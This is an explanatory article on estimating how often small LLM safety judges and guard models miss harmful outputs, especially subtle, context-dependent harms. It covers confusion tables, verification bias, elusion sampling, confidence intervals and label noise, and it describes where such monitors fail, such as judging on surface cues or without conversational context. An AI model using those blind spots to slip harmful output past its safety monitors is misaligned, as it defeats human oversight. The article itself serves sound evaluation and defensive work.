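# Measuring how often small LLM judges miss subtle harms

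## What is a judge's miss rate, and what counts as a subtle harm?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads a piece of text, usually another model's output, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers place judges between a model and its users to block harmful answers, and researchers use them in tests to count how often a model gives harmful answers. People cannot read every output of a widely used system, so the judge reads everything and people label a sample. Researchers score the judge against these human labels, called reference labels.

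A judge's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful outputs that it labels safe. A judge can also make the opposite error and flag a harmless output, which wastes a reviewer's time or blocks a useful answer. Misses are harder to notice because nobody rechecks an output that has passed, while a false alarm usually reaches someone who can correct it.

### How a judge returns a verdict

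In the simplest design, the judge answers with one word. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models this way, limiting some runs to ten tokens (words or parts of words) and allowing others up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning before the verdict. A program then extracts the verdict from the reply. The smallest Llama model tested, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size), gave no readable verdict in about 6% of its ten-token replies. Anyone computing a miss rate needs a rule for such replies, since a judge that gives no readable verdict on a harmful output has not caught the harm.

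Other judges return a number, and a person chooses the threshold. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that scores each text on seven categories of harm. It prints "unsafe" with the codes of any categories whose scores reach their threshold, which is 0.5 by default, or "safe" if none do. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. A miss rate therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and threshold, and changing either can change the rate.

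Guard models are judges trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. Most read a list of hazards and return a label, often with the category of the violation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the Qwen Team's guard, which has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. The same model has two miss rates because users can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

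Most guards are small. Those in the comparison table of *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Small judge" here means a judge of up to about 30 billion parameters, or a vendor's cheapest tier. People use small judges mostly because they are cheaper and faster. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) needed hundreds of passes over 440 unsafe requests and their answers. As the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 260 seconds per pass, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with extra training on human labels took about 11 seconds and agreed with people slightly more often. A small judge can also run on the user's own machines, so private text stays there and the model does not change without notice.

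Even a small judge can slow responses in live use, which gives developers a reason to choose a still smaller one. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on monitoring dialogue, reports tests in which a 4-billion-parameter guard that checked text as the main model wrote it added 79% to the average response time.

The accuracy of small LLM judges depends heavily on the task. The best judge in *SLMJury*, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, gave the right verdict on about 90% of answers to mathematics, science and general-reasoning questions. But it could compare each answer with a reference answer, which a judge looking for harm does not have.

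### Explicit harm, subtle harm and leakage

Explicit harm is visible in the wording of a single output. If a user asks how to make a fake bank statement and the model replies with a list of steps, a reader can see the problem from the reply alone.

Subtle harm depends on implication, tone, context or earlier turns of the conversation. Some papers call it "covert" or "implicit" harm. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving two invented peoples. Asked which qualities matter for leadership, a model replies that Karethians have historically seemed more resilient under pressure, while many see the Dravaren as nurturing and better suited to supporting roles. The reply is prejudiced because it implies that one group should lead and the other should support, even though it contains no insult or instruction.

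A harm can also be subtle because it depends on context, even when no prejudice is involved. *AERIC* describes replies that stay polite and supportive while drifting towards unsafe medical guidance or encouragement of self-harm. A judge that receives only the last reply, such as "Yes, you can double it", can't tell whether the advice is about a pancake recipe, where it is fine, or a prescription, where it could be dangerous.

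Leakage is an output that discloses protected information or lets a reader infer it. Suppose a company tells its office assistant to keep salaries private, and the assistant remarks that Ana earns exactly twice what Ben does. Anyone who knows Ben's pay can now work out Ana's, though the reply states neither salary. Guard models cover some leakage. Qwen3Guard has a category for the unauthorised sharing of personal details, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues add leaks of confidential company information to theirs. They note that no public standard covers such leaks and that there is no public collection of examples for training a detector.

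Guard categories sort harms by topic, such as violence, self-harm or privacy, so a slur and the remark about the Dravaren both count as bias. The "controversial" label comes closer to identifying subtle harms, but it marks borderline cases, including those on which reasonable policies differ. To create it, the Qwen Team trained a stricter and a looser version of the classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then applied the label where the two disagreed. A subtle harm can be clear-cut to someone who has read the whole conversation, so a researcher who wants a miss rate for subtle harm has to ask the human annotators to mark which harms are subtle.

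### The two-by-two table

Measuring a miss rate starts with four counts. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) publish a set of these counts that is easy to work through. The paper is about a defence that makes audio-language models, which take spoken questions, refuse harmful requests. They used an LLM judge to decide whether each attack had succeeded, then had people label 500 of the outputs as safe or unsafe. The annotators did not know which model had produced an output, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

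| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: harmful | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Humans: safe | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

Every measure of the judge is a ratio of these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of harmful outputs that the judge flagged | 183/186 | 98.4% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful outputs that the judge called safe | 3/186 | 1.6% |
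| Specificity | Share of harmless outputs that the judge called safe | 271/314 | 86.3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that were harmful | 183/226 | 81.0% |
| False omission rate | Share of outputs called safe that were harmful | 3/274 | 1.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all outputs on which judge and humans agreed | 454/500 | 90.8% |

Lin and colleagues mistakenly give the false-negative rate as 3/500, or 0.6%. The miss rate is the chance that a harmful output gets past the judge, so the 314 harmless outputs don't belong in the denominator. Including them makes the figure depend on how much harmless text the sample contains. Adding another 500 harmless outputs would lower it to 0.3%, even if the judge made the same three errors. A judge that missed all 186 harmful outputs would have a miss rate of 37.2% by this method, instead of 100%.

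Here the correction moves a small number to a slightly larger one. It matters more in Said and Sani (2025), *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, a study of harmful requests in English and Hausa. Two experts checked 270 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model of undisclosed size, and the paper reports a false-negative rate of 9.6%. That is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses. The other published figures allow a reconstruction of the table:

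- Judge and experts agreed on 234 responses, which leaves 36 errors: 26 misses and 10 false alarms.
- Precision was 94.4%, so with 10 false alarms the judge must have flagged about 169 harmful responses correctly.
- Adding the 26 misses gives about 195 harmful responses, and 26/195 is about 13%.

The false-alarm rate has the same denominator problem. The paper reports 3.7%, but 10 false alarms among about 75 harmless responses is also about 13%. Said and Sani describe the 26 misses as subtle harms that the annotators caught.

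*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of past tasks, calculates recall correctly. The human annotator marked 83 of the responses given without memory as unsafe. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, flagged 79 of those 83, so the paper reports a recall of 0.95.

### What the SARSteer audit measured

The judge in the audit was small. A footnote in *SARSteer* identifies the model that scored the attacks as the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral from *SORRY-Bench*. Xie and colleagues trained it to classify a response to an unsafe request as a "fulfillment" or a "refusal". A response counts as fulfillment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it also includes warnings. Because this tests for explicit harm in answers to openly harmful questions, the 1.6% is evidence about explicit harm only.

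In all 43 false alarms, the audio model refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a lawful alternative, but the judge flagged the response anyway. These responses are refusals under the *SORRY-Bench* rule, so the judge erred by its own standard as well as by the annotators'. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to surface cues, meaning that the topic sounded harmful even though the content was not. A judge that relies on such cues could catch openly harmful answers but miss harm that lacks them, though the audit did not test this.

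The researchers stratified the 500 outputs, drawing them from set groups: five audio models, each with and without the defence, plus two kinds of deliberate attack on one of the models. They did not select outputs by the judge's verdict, so recall, and therefore the miss rate, can be calculated directly from the table. A sample with, say, equal numbers of flagged and passed outputs would need reweighting first. But the mix is artificial. It included undefended models and deliberate attacks, and its prevalence, the share of all outputs that are truly harmful, was 37.2%. Precision and the false omission rate both shift with prevalence, even when the judge's recall and specificity stay the same.

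### Why accuracy and agreement can hide misses

Suppose 1 output in 100 is harmful, and a judge calls all outputs safe without reading them. It is right 99% of the time but misses every harmful output. Even its false omission rate, the share of outputs it calls safe that are harmful, is only 1%.

The *SARSteer* judge has a recall of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. In the same setting, where 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, it would catch about 98 of the harmful outputs but also flag about 1,356 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its accuracy would be 86.4%, well below that of the judge that does nothing, so choosing between the two on accuracy would mean picking the useless one.

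Many studies instead report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each uses each label. Its formula is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the *SARSteer* audit, observed agreement (p_o) is 0.908 and chance agreement (p_e) is 0.512, which gives the published kappa of 0.811. Kappa is useful for detecting a judge that calls everything safe, because such a judge scores exactly 0. But kappa also depends on how common harm is. If only 1% of items were harmful, the *SARSteer* judge's kappa would fall from 0.81 to about 0.11, even though its miss rate would stay at 1.6%.

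A worse problem is that kappa does not distinguish misses from false alarms. If the two kinds of error in the audit were swapped, the judge would miss 43 harmful outputs and wrongly flag 3 harmless ones. Its miss rate would rise from 1.6% to 19% (43/226), but accuracy would still be 90.8% and kappa would still be 0.811. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and the headline measure in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, would also stay the same, at 88.8%.

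Some judges produce more misses than false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compares the verdicts of several LLM judges with human labels. For Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, misses outnumbered false alarms by about fourteen to one under one prompt, almost exactly the reverse of the *SARSteer* ratio. A second prompt raised the ratio to twenty to one, and adding worked examples lowered it to about five to one. Grok and Gemini also had more misses than false alarms, while ChatGPT had more false alarms than misses under every prompt.

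## How is the miss rate estimated from human labels?

A judge's misses are all among the outputs it labeled safe, which people seldom read. Suppose a judge screens 10,000 outputs and flags 300. Reviewers check all 300 to decide what to block, and find that 240 are harmful. Nobody checks the 9,700 that the judge labeled safe, which could include no harmful outputs or several hundred. The team therefore knows the judge's precision (80%) but can't estimate its miss rate.

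### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem. Doctors usually biopsy patients with abnormal scans and send the rest home. Calculating the scan's sensitivity from the biopsied patients alone will overestimate it, because most of the cancers it missed are in people who never had a biopsy. This is called verification bias, and the statisticians Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983.

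*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. This is too high because few patients with normal scans have a biopsy, so most of the cancers the scan misses are not counted. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans (50/75 of 100) and 50 among the normal ones (5/40 of 400). The scan therefore catches about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

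Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* collects several surveys of the medical literature. In one, Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another survey found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

The Begg–Greenes correction works only if the test result alone determines who gets checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that when doctors also use other information to choose patients, even the predictive values (precision and its counterpart for negative results) are biased. A team that reads outputs the judge cleared only after a user complains has this problem. Users may never complain about a reply that flattered them into a bad decision, so complaints are a poor guide to how much subtle harm the judge missed.

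A similar error occurs when cleared outputs get a weaker check than flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of disease. If experts examine a judge's flagged outputs while a hurried annotator skims the cleared ones, the annotator will probably overlook some of the same subtle harms as the judge, and the estimated miss rate will be too low.

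### Sampling the discarded pile

In litigation, each side may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, and software often picks out the relevant ones from millions of others. Lawyers routinely check for missed documents with an elusion test, which examines a random sample of the documents the search left behind. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate, also called the false omission rate. The law firm Sidley describes a US patent case about neck-worn fans in which the two sides disputed missing emails. The order that settled the procedure required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and run an elusion test.

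A 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, described by Grossman and Cormack (2020) in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, helps explain the lawyers' caution. Lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and they could not have told from those documents how many others they had missed.

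In the running example, reviewers draw 500 of the 9,700 cleared outputs at random and find that 10 of them, or 2%, are harmful. Applying that rate to all 9,700 gives an estimate of 194 missed harmful outputs. The judge caught 240, so its miss rate is about 194/(194 + 240), or 45%.

The elusion rate of 2% sounds much better than that, and Grossman and Cormack write that elusion by itself "conveys no useful information". It becomes useful in combination with two other numbers. If *e* is the elusion rate, *C* the number of cleared outputs and *H* the number of harmful outputs caught, then

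miss rate = *eC* / (*eC* + *H*).

*H* has to come from human labels too. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from the e-discovery association ACEDS, warns that reviewing only the discard pile can overestimate recall. This can happen when a team assumes that every flagged output is harmful. Had the team in the example assumed this about its 300 flagged outputs, it would have estimated a miss rate of 39%.

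Some systems have more than two piles because they first run a keyword filter, which takes little compute, and send the judge only the outputs it selects. If the filter passes on 85% of harmful outputs and the judge catches 85% of those, the system catches 72%. The system therefore misses 28% of harmful outputs, although the judge misses only 15% of the ones it sees. Estimating the system's miss rate requires a sample of the outputs the filter discarded.

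### The procedure

Grossman and Cormack set out a protocol for legal review, adapted from a 2018 court order in an antitrust case about chicken. It carries over to judges with few changes:

1. Write down what counts as harm, and what counts as a flag, before anyone labels.
2. Sort the outputs into piles by what happened to them: flagged, cleared, filtered out earlier, no verdict.
3. Draw a random sample from each pile and record each item's chance of selection.
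4. Shuffle the samples together and have people label them without seeing the verdict, the score or the pile. For subtle harm, show them the whole conversation, even if the judge saw only the last reply.
5. Weight each labelled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.
6. Add up the weights of the missed harmful items and divide by the total weight of all harmful items, separately for each type of harm.
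7. Put an interval around each result.

The estimated miss rate depends on what counts as a flag. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its LLM judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations. But the check that decided whether a conversation had failed did not use the judge's quality scores, and it failed none of the 220. Counting the notes as flags would credit the judge with some detections, while counting only the final decision would credit it with none.

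Grossman and Cormack sample 400 documents that the search identified as relevant, 400 that a human reviewer rejected and 1,600 that the software discarded. The last sample is the largest because relevant documents are rarest in that group.

The weights correct for these unequal chances of selection. In the running example, each flagged output was certain to be selected, so it counts once. Each cleared output had a 500 in 9,700 chance, so each one in the sample counts as 19.4 outputs. The 10 misses in the sample therefore give an estimate of 194 misses, as before. If the team pooled its labels without the weights, it would count 10 misses among 250 harmful outputs and report a miss rate of 4%.

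Step 6 is to estimate separate miss rates for explicit and subtle harms, because a single rate can hide a large difference between them. Suppose the 240 harmful outputs the judge caught included 220 explicit and 20 subtle ones, while the 10 it missed in the sample included 2 explicit and 8 subtle ones.

| Type of harm | Caught | Found in 500 cleared | Estimated missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
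|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 220 | 2 | 39 | 15% | 5% to 39% |
| Subtle | 20 | 8 | 155 | 89% | 80% to 94% |
| All | 240 | 10 | 194 | 45% | 31% to 60% |

The overall figure of 45% isn't accurate for either explicit or subtle harm, and it would change with the mix of the two even if the judge stayed the same.

### How wide is the interval?

The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula. For a share *p* observed in *n* items it is

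( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 harmful items in 500 it runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. Multiplying by 9,700 gives between 106 and 353 missed outputs, and adding the 240 caught to each denominator gives a miss rate between 31% and 60%. The flagged pile contributes no sampling error here because reviewers labelled all of it. If they had labelled only a sample of it, the interval would have to allow for that sample as well.

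The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would have given 24% to 57%. It relies on a normal approximation that is poor for rare events. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations whose true values were known, and counted how often each kind of interval contained them. With 100 items, the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When the sample contains no harmful items, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which makes the estimate look certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times, also did badly in their simulations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using them for small evaluations. Arawjo's software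 reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

If a random sample of *n* items contains no harmful ones, the rule of three gives about 3/*n* as the 95% upper confidence limit on the true share of harmful items. If the true share is *p*, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and cautions drug researchers against concluding from "zero events detected" that a drug is safe.

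Even if reviewers had found no harm in the 500 cleared outputs, the upper bound under the rule would still be 0.6% of the pile, or 58 missed outputs. Since the judge caught 240 harmful outputs, it could still be missing nearly 20% of all harmful outputs.

Zhang and colleagues had people read every transcript in one batch of 100 conversations, which removes verification bias. The reviewers confirmed 23 defects, mostly quality failures such as mishandled orders, and the system's check had caught none of them. The upper limit on the check's recall is 13% by the rule of three and 14.3% by the Wilson interval. The Wilson limit is slightly higher because it is two-sided, while the rule of three is one-sided. In another batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, giving an interval for recall of 6% to 55%. With so few defects, the miss rate remains uncertain even when people review every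 transcript.

Estimates based on a handful of misses are also unstable. In Cronin and Vickers's screening example, the corrected sensitivity is 57% if 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans are found to have cancer, 77% if 2 are, 87% if 1 is and 100% if none are. They cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In the running example, one harmful item in the 500 would imply a miss rate of about 7%, and two would imply 14%.

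### How many labels are enough?

The rule of three also helps a team plan how many outputs to label. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the team needs about 60 outputs known to be harmful if the judge catches them all, since 3/60 is 5%. It needs 93 if the judge misses one, and 124 if the judge misses two.

These are counts of harmful outputs, because harmless outputs in the sample don't make the estimate of the miss rate more precise. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, and their measure of uncertainty in the judge's recall depends on the number of failures in the human-labelled set. In one of their simulations, that set had 100 items and the limit was 25%, so a model at the limit would supply about 25 failures from which to estimate recall. All the practical methods they compared did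 worse than an ideal version given the judge's exact error rates, a difference they call the "Oracle Gap".

Harmful outputs are usually much rarer than that. In the running example, about 4.3% of outputs are harmful, so finding 60 harmful ones by sampling at random from all 10,000 would take about 1,400 labels. If only 1% were harmful, it would take 6,000. This is why lawyers often prefer elusion tests. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* notes that random samples large enough to estimate recall become burdensome when few documents are relevant.

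Sampling the discard pile does not remove the difficulty, though. To show a miss rate below 5% with 240 harmful outputs caught, the team would have to show that the cleared pile holds no more than 12. By the rule of three this takes about 2,300 cleared outputs without a single harmful one. (The true number is nearer 2,000, because such a sample would be a sizeable part of the pile.)

Separating the two piles also saves little labelling on its own. The team in the example labelled 800 outputs, 300 flagged and 500 cleared, and got an interval of 31% to 60%. A plain random sample of 800 from all 10,000 would contain about 35 harmful outputs, of which the judge would have missed about 16, giving an interval of roughly 30% to 62%. Teams often label the flagged pile anyway while running the system, in which case the first design needs less new labelling. But the width of the interval depends mainly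 on how many misses turn up, so narrowing it substantially requires finding more of them.

### Looking harder where misses are likely

If the judge returns a score, an output just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one with a score near zero. A second detector, preferably of a different kind, can also flag suspicious outputs that the judge cleared. The team then samples outputs suspected by either method heavily and the rest lightly, which is called stratified sampling.

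Suppose a second detector marks 1,000 of the 9,700 cleared outputs. The team labels 200 of these and finds 30 harmful, then labels 300 of the remaining 8,700 and finds 2 harmful. Each labelled output represents 5 outputs in the first group and 29 in the second, so the estimate is 150 + 58 = 208 missed outputs, for a miss rate of 46%. The team still labels 500 cleared outputs, but the estimate is about as precise as one from 800 drawn at random. Weighting matters even more here than before, because counting the 32 misses without weights would give a miss rate of 12%.

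The 8,700 outputs that neither detector marked need to be sampled, even though reading them turns up few harms, because they include every harm that both detectors missed. Even if the 300 labelled outputs had contained no harms, the rule of three would allow up to 87 harmful outputs in this group. Two detectors trained on similar data may well overlook the same subtle harms, and a sample taken only from their disagreements would contain none of these.

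Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives the general theory. Researchers commonly collect human ratings to show that a judge agrees with people, then discard them and rely on the judge. Kim proposes a two-stage design instead. In the first stage the judge rates every output, and in the second people rate a subsample, with selection chances that the researcher sets in advance. The estimate of the average human rating over *N* outputs is

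(1/*N*) Σ [ *m*ᵢ + (*δ*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) ],

where *m*ᵢ is the human rating predicted from the judge's rating, *y*ᵢ is the actual human rating, *δ*ᵢ is 1 if a person rated the output and 0 otherwise, and *π*ᵢ is the chance of selection. The formula starts from the prediction for every output and then adds the prediction errors found in the subsample, weighted up to the full set. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the researcher knows the selection chances exactly.

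Kim's estimator is for an average, such as the share of outputs that are harmful. A miss rate is a ratio of two averages: the share of outputs that are both harmful and cleared by the judge, divided by the share that are harmful. The same weights apply to both averages.

The better a judge predicts people's ratings, the fewer human ratings are needed. If *n\** human ratings would be enough without a judge, and *ρ*² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings, at least *n\**(1 − *ρ*²) are still needed with one, however many outputs the judge rates. With *n\** = 200 and *ρ*² = 0.7, the minimum is 60, and Kim calculates that 65 human ratings suffice if the judge rates 2,000 outputs. A yes-or-no judge helps less with estimating misses because it gives every output in the cleared pile the same verdict, so the verdict cannot predict which of them are harmful. Reducing the labelling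 there requires a score or a second detector.

Kim also shows how to divide the labelling between groups. In an example with two groups of 500 outputs, the judge predicts human ratings well in one (*ρ*² = 0.8) and badly in the other (0.3). The design that needs the fewest human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. A poor design that takes most of its ratings from the first group needs 195 for the same precision. The saving is much smaller when compared with sampling both groups at the same rate. It was at most 12.9% in Kim's calculations, and barely 2% with a moderate difference between the groups.

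The researcher needs a pilot study to estimate *ρ*², and Kim cautions that an optimistic pilot leads to too few human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also start with a pilot in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they correct a reported score for the judge's errors. Their pilot has, for example, 10 items for each true label, and they use it to decide whether to spend further labels on measuring the judge's sensitivity or its specificity.

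### Planted test cases

The team can collect 60 harmful outputs more quickly by writing them. It then mixes them with ordinary traffic and counts how many the judge flags, so it doesn't have to search the outputs the judge cleared.

The resulting miss rate applies to harms like the planted ones, and someone asked to write a harmful reply is likely to write one that is recognisably harmful. Medical researchers call the corresponding problem in their field spectrum bias. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that when a study recruits sick and healthy patients separately, the sick patients tend to be more clear-cut cases than a doctor sees in practice, which makes the test look better than it is. This is a serious weakness when measuring subtle harm, because a planted example has to be subtle enough to resemble real harm and clear enough for everyone to agree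 on its label.

Planted cases are therefore more useful for showing that a judge is bad than for showing that it is good. If a judge misses half of a set of fairly obvious planted harms, there is little reason to expect it to do better on real ones, but even if it catches all 60, its miss rate on real harms could still be high. Grossman and Cormack similarly distinguish between testing legal software in advance on past cases and checking its results on the case at hand, and say that neither can replace the other.

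They also recommend searching the discard pile for kinds of document that the software may have overlooked. For a judge, this could mean searching cleared outputs for medication doses or mentions of a particular ethnic group. Such a search may turn up a category of missed harm that a random sample of 500 would not contain. Outputs found this way have no known probability of selection, so they cannot be used to estimate the miss rate, but they can show which groups to sample more heavily next time.

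### Several outputs from one conversation

The intervals so far assume that labelled outputs are independent, but outputs from the same conversation are not. A model that has begun to encourage a user's eating disorder is likely to continue in its next reply, so ten harmful replies from one conversation are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity between items in the same group. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. The clustered calculation adds a term to the usual squared standard error for each pair of items in the same group. The term is positive if both items are above the average or both are below it, so the total grows when harmful replies occur together. For example, if a sample of 500 outputs consists of 50 ten-reply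 conversations, and all 10 harmful replies are in one of them, the standard error of the 2% harm rate rises from 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points.

The effect of clustering varies widely in real data. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On a second reading test it was only 10% larger. On a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages it was 1.9 times as large, and at that ratio 500 labels give about as much information as 140 independent ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies clustered errors to evaluations with one row of data per item. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered formula gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups, and they prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own rate.

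A team can avoid most of the problem by sampling one cleared reply from each of many conversations. A reply in a long conversation is then less likely to be selected than one in a short conversation, so the team needs to weight each sampled reply in proportion to the number of cleared replies in its conversation. Without these weights, the estimate would under-count harms that develop over many turns.

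### Refusals and unreadable verdicts

Some outputs get no verdict. The judge may refuse to assess a disturbing text, run out of tokens before answering, or reply in a form the program cannot read. Dropping these outputs from the calculation can bias the result. In their review, Begg and McNeil (1988) list the omission of uninterpretable results among the main sources of bias in assessments of new radiological tests.

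The bias is worst when missing verdicts are concentrated among harmful outputs, which is plausible for a judge trained to avoid harmful material. Suppose the judge gave no readable verdict on another 200 outputs, beyond the 10,000 in the example, and people labelled all 200 and found 30 harmful. Dropping the 200 leaves the miss rate at 45%. Counting the 30 as misses raises it to 48%, and counting them as caught lowers it to 42%.

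The choice should depend on what the system does with such outputs. If it delivers them to the user, the 30 are misses. If it blocks them or sends them to a person, the 30 are caught, but the 170 harmless ones count as false alarms. A benchmark has no such system, so a researcher can report the rate both ways.

In either case, the outputs without a verdict should form a separate group with its own random sample, so that their rate of harm can be estimated without assuming that they resemble either the flagged or the cleared outputs. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does the equivalent for a breast cancer test that can come back positive, negative or "suspect". It keeps the suspect results as a third row in the table and applies the Begg–Greenes correction to each row separately, so that the disease rate among unverified suspect cases is estimated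 from verified suspect cases.

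## What if the human labels are wrong or disputed?

The calculations so far treat the human labels as correct. That is usually reasonable for explicit harm, but subtle harm is harder to label. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply is prejudiced, and missing context or a polite tone can mislead human labelers as well as LLM judges.

### How label errors change the miss rate

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are truly harmful. If the judge flags 40 of them and no harmless outputs, its true miss rate is 20%. The measured miss rate depends on which outputs the annotators mislabel.

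| Human labels | Labelled harmful | Of these, cleared by the judge | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 19 harmless outputs wrongly marked harmful | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| Only 35 harms recognised, all among the judge's 40 | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| Only 35 harms recognised, 28 flagged and 7 cleared | 35 | 7 | 20% |

The 19 wrong labels are 2% of the 950 harmless outputs, but they more than double the measured miss rate. When harm is rare, even careful annotators can wrongly label a lot of harmless outputs as harmful. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports a similar problem in medicine, where the measured sensitivity is too low when a test and its reference both rely on unreliable expert readings.

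If the annotators recognise 35 harms, the judge's measured miss rate depends on which ones they overlook. If they overlook all 10 that the judge missed, the measured miss rate is zero. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes the same effect in screening trials, where unrecognised cases drop out of the denominator and sensitivity comes out too high. If the annotators overlook harms the judge caught and harms it missed at the same rate, the estimate is still 20%. The first kind of error is probably more common with subtle harms, since whatever makes a harm hard for the judge to spot may make it hard for people too.

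A team that knew its annotators' error rates could correct for them. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation*, a study of software that reads head scans for signs of stroke, had no measure of how reliable its human readers were. The researchers therefore recalculated the software's accuracy under a range of assumptions about them. The same exercise for the 42% case, assuming that the annotators recognise every real harm and that their errors are unrelated to the judge's, gives:

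| Assumed share of harmless outputs labelled correctly | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 41% |
| 99% | 33% |
| 98% | 20% |
| 97% | 0.5% |

If we assume the annotators are 96% accurate, the calculation gives a negative number of misses, so that assumption is inconsistent with the data. Few teams know their annotators' accuracy to within a percentage point, and in this example a one-point change can move the estimated miss rate from 20% to almost zero.

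### How much readers disagree

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a Gemini judge labelled the same sample of prompt-response pairs. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful, the other marked 103, and the judge marked 163. The published agreement figures fit a sample of 1,050 pairs, which would mean that both people marked 93 pairs, the first alone marked 68, and the second alone marked 10.

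The judge missed 23 of the 161 pairs that the first person labeled harmful (14%), and 9 of the 103 that the second person labeled harmful (9%). But the second person also didn't label as harmful 68 (42%) of the first person's 161 pairs. Some of the judge's 14% may therefore be differences of opinion that would also arise between two people.

Experts also disagree with each other. The two who checked the judge for Said and Sani had a kappa of 0.692. If each marked about as many responses harmful as the final labels did, they disagreed on roughly 33 of the 270 responses. The judge differed from the final labels on 36.

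Agreement also varies with the type of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compares a GPT-4o judge with human annotators. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for gender and caste discrimination, and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. Part of the gap could be due to differences in how common harm is in each category, which also affect kappa.

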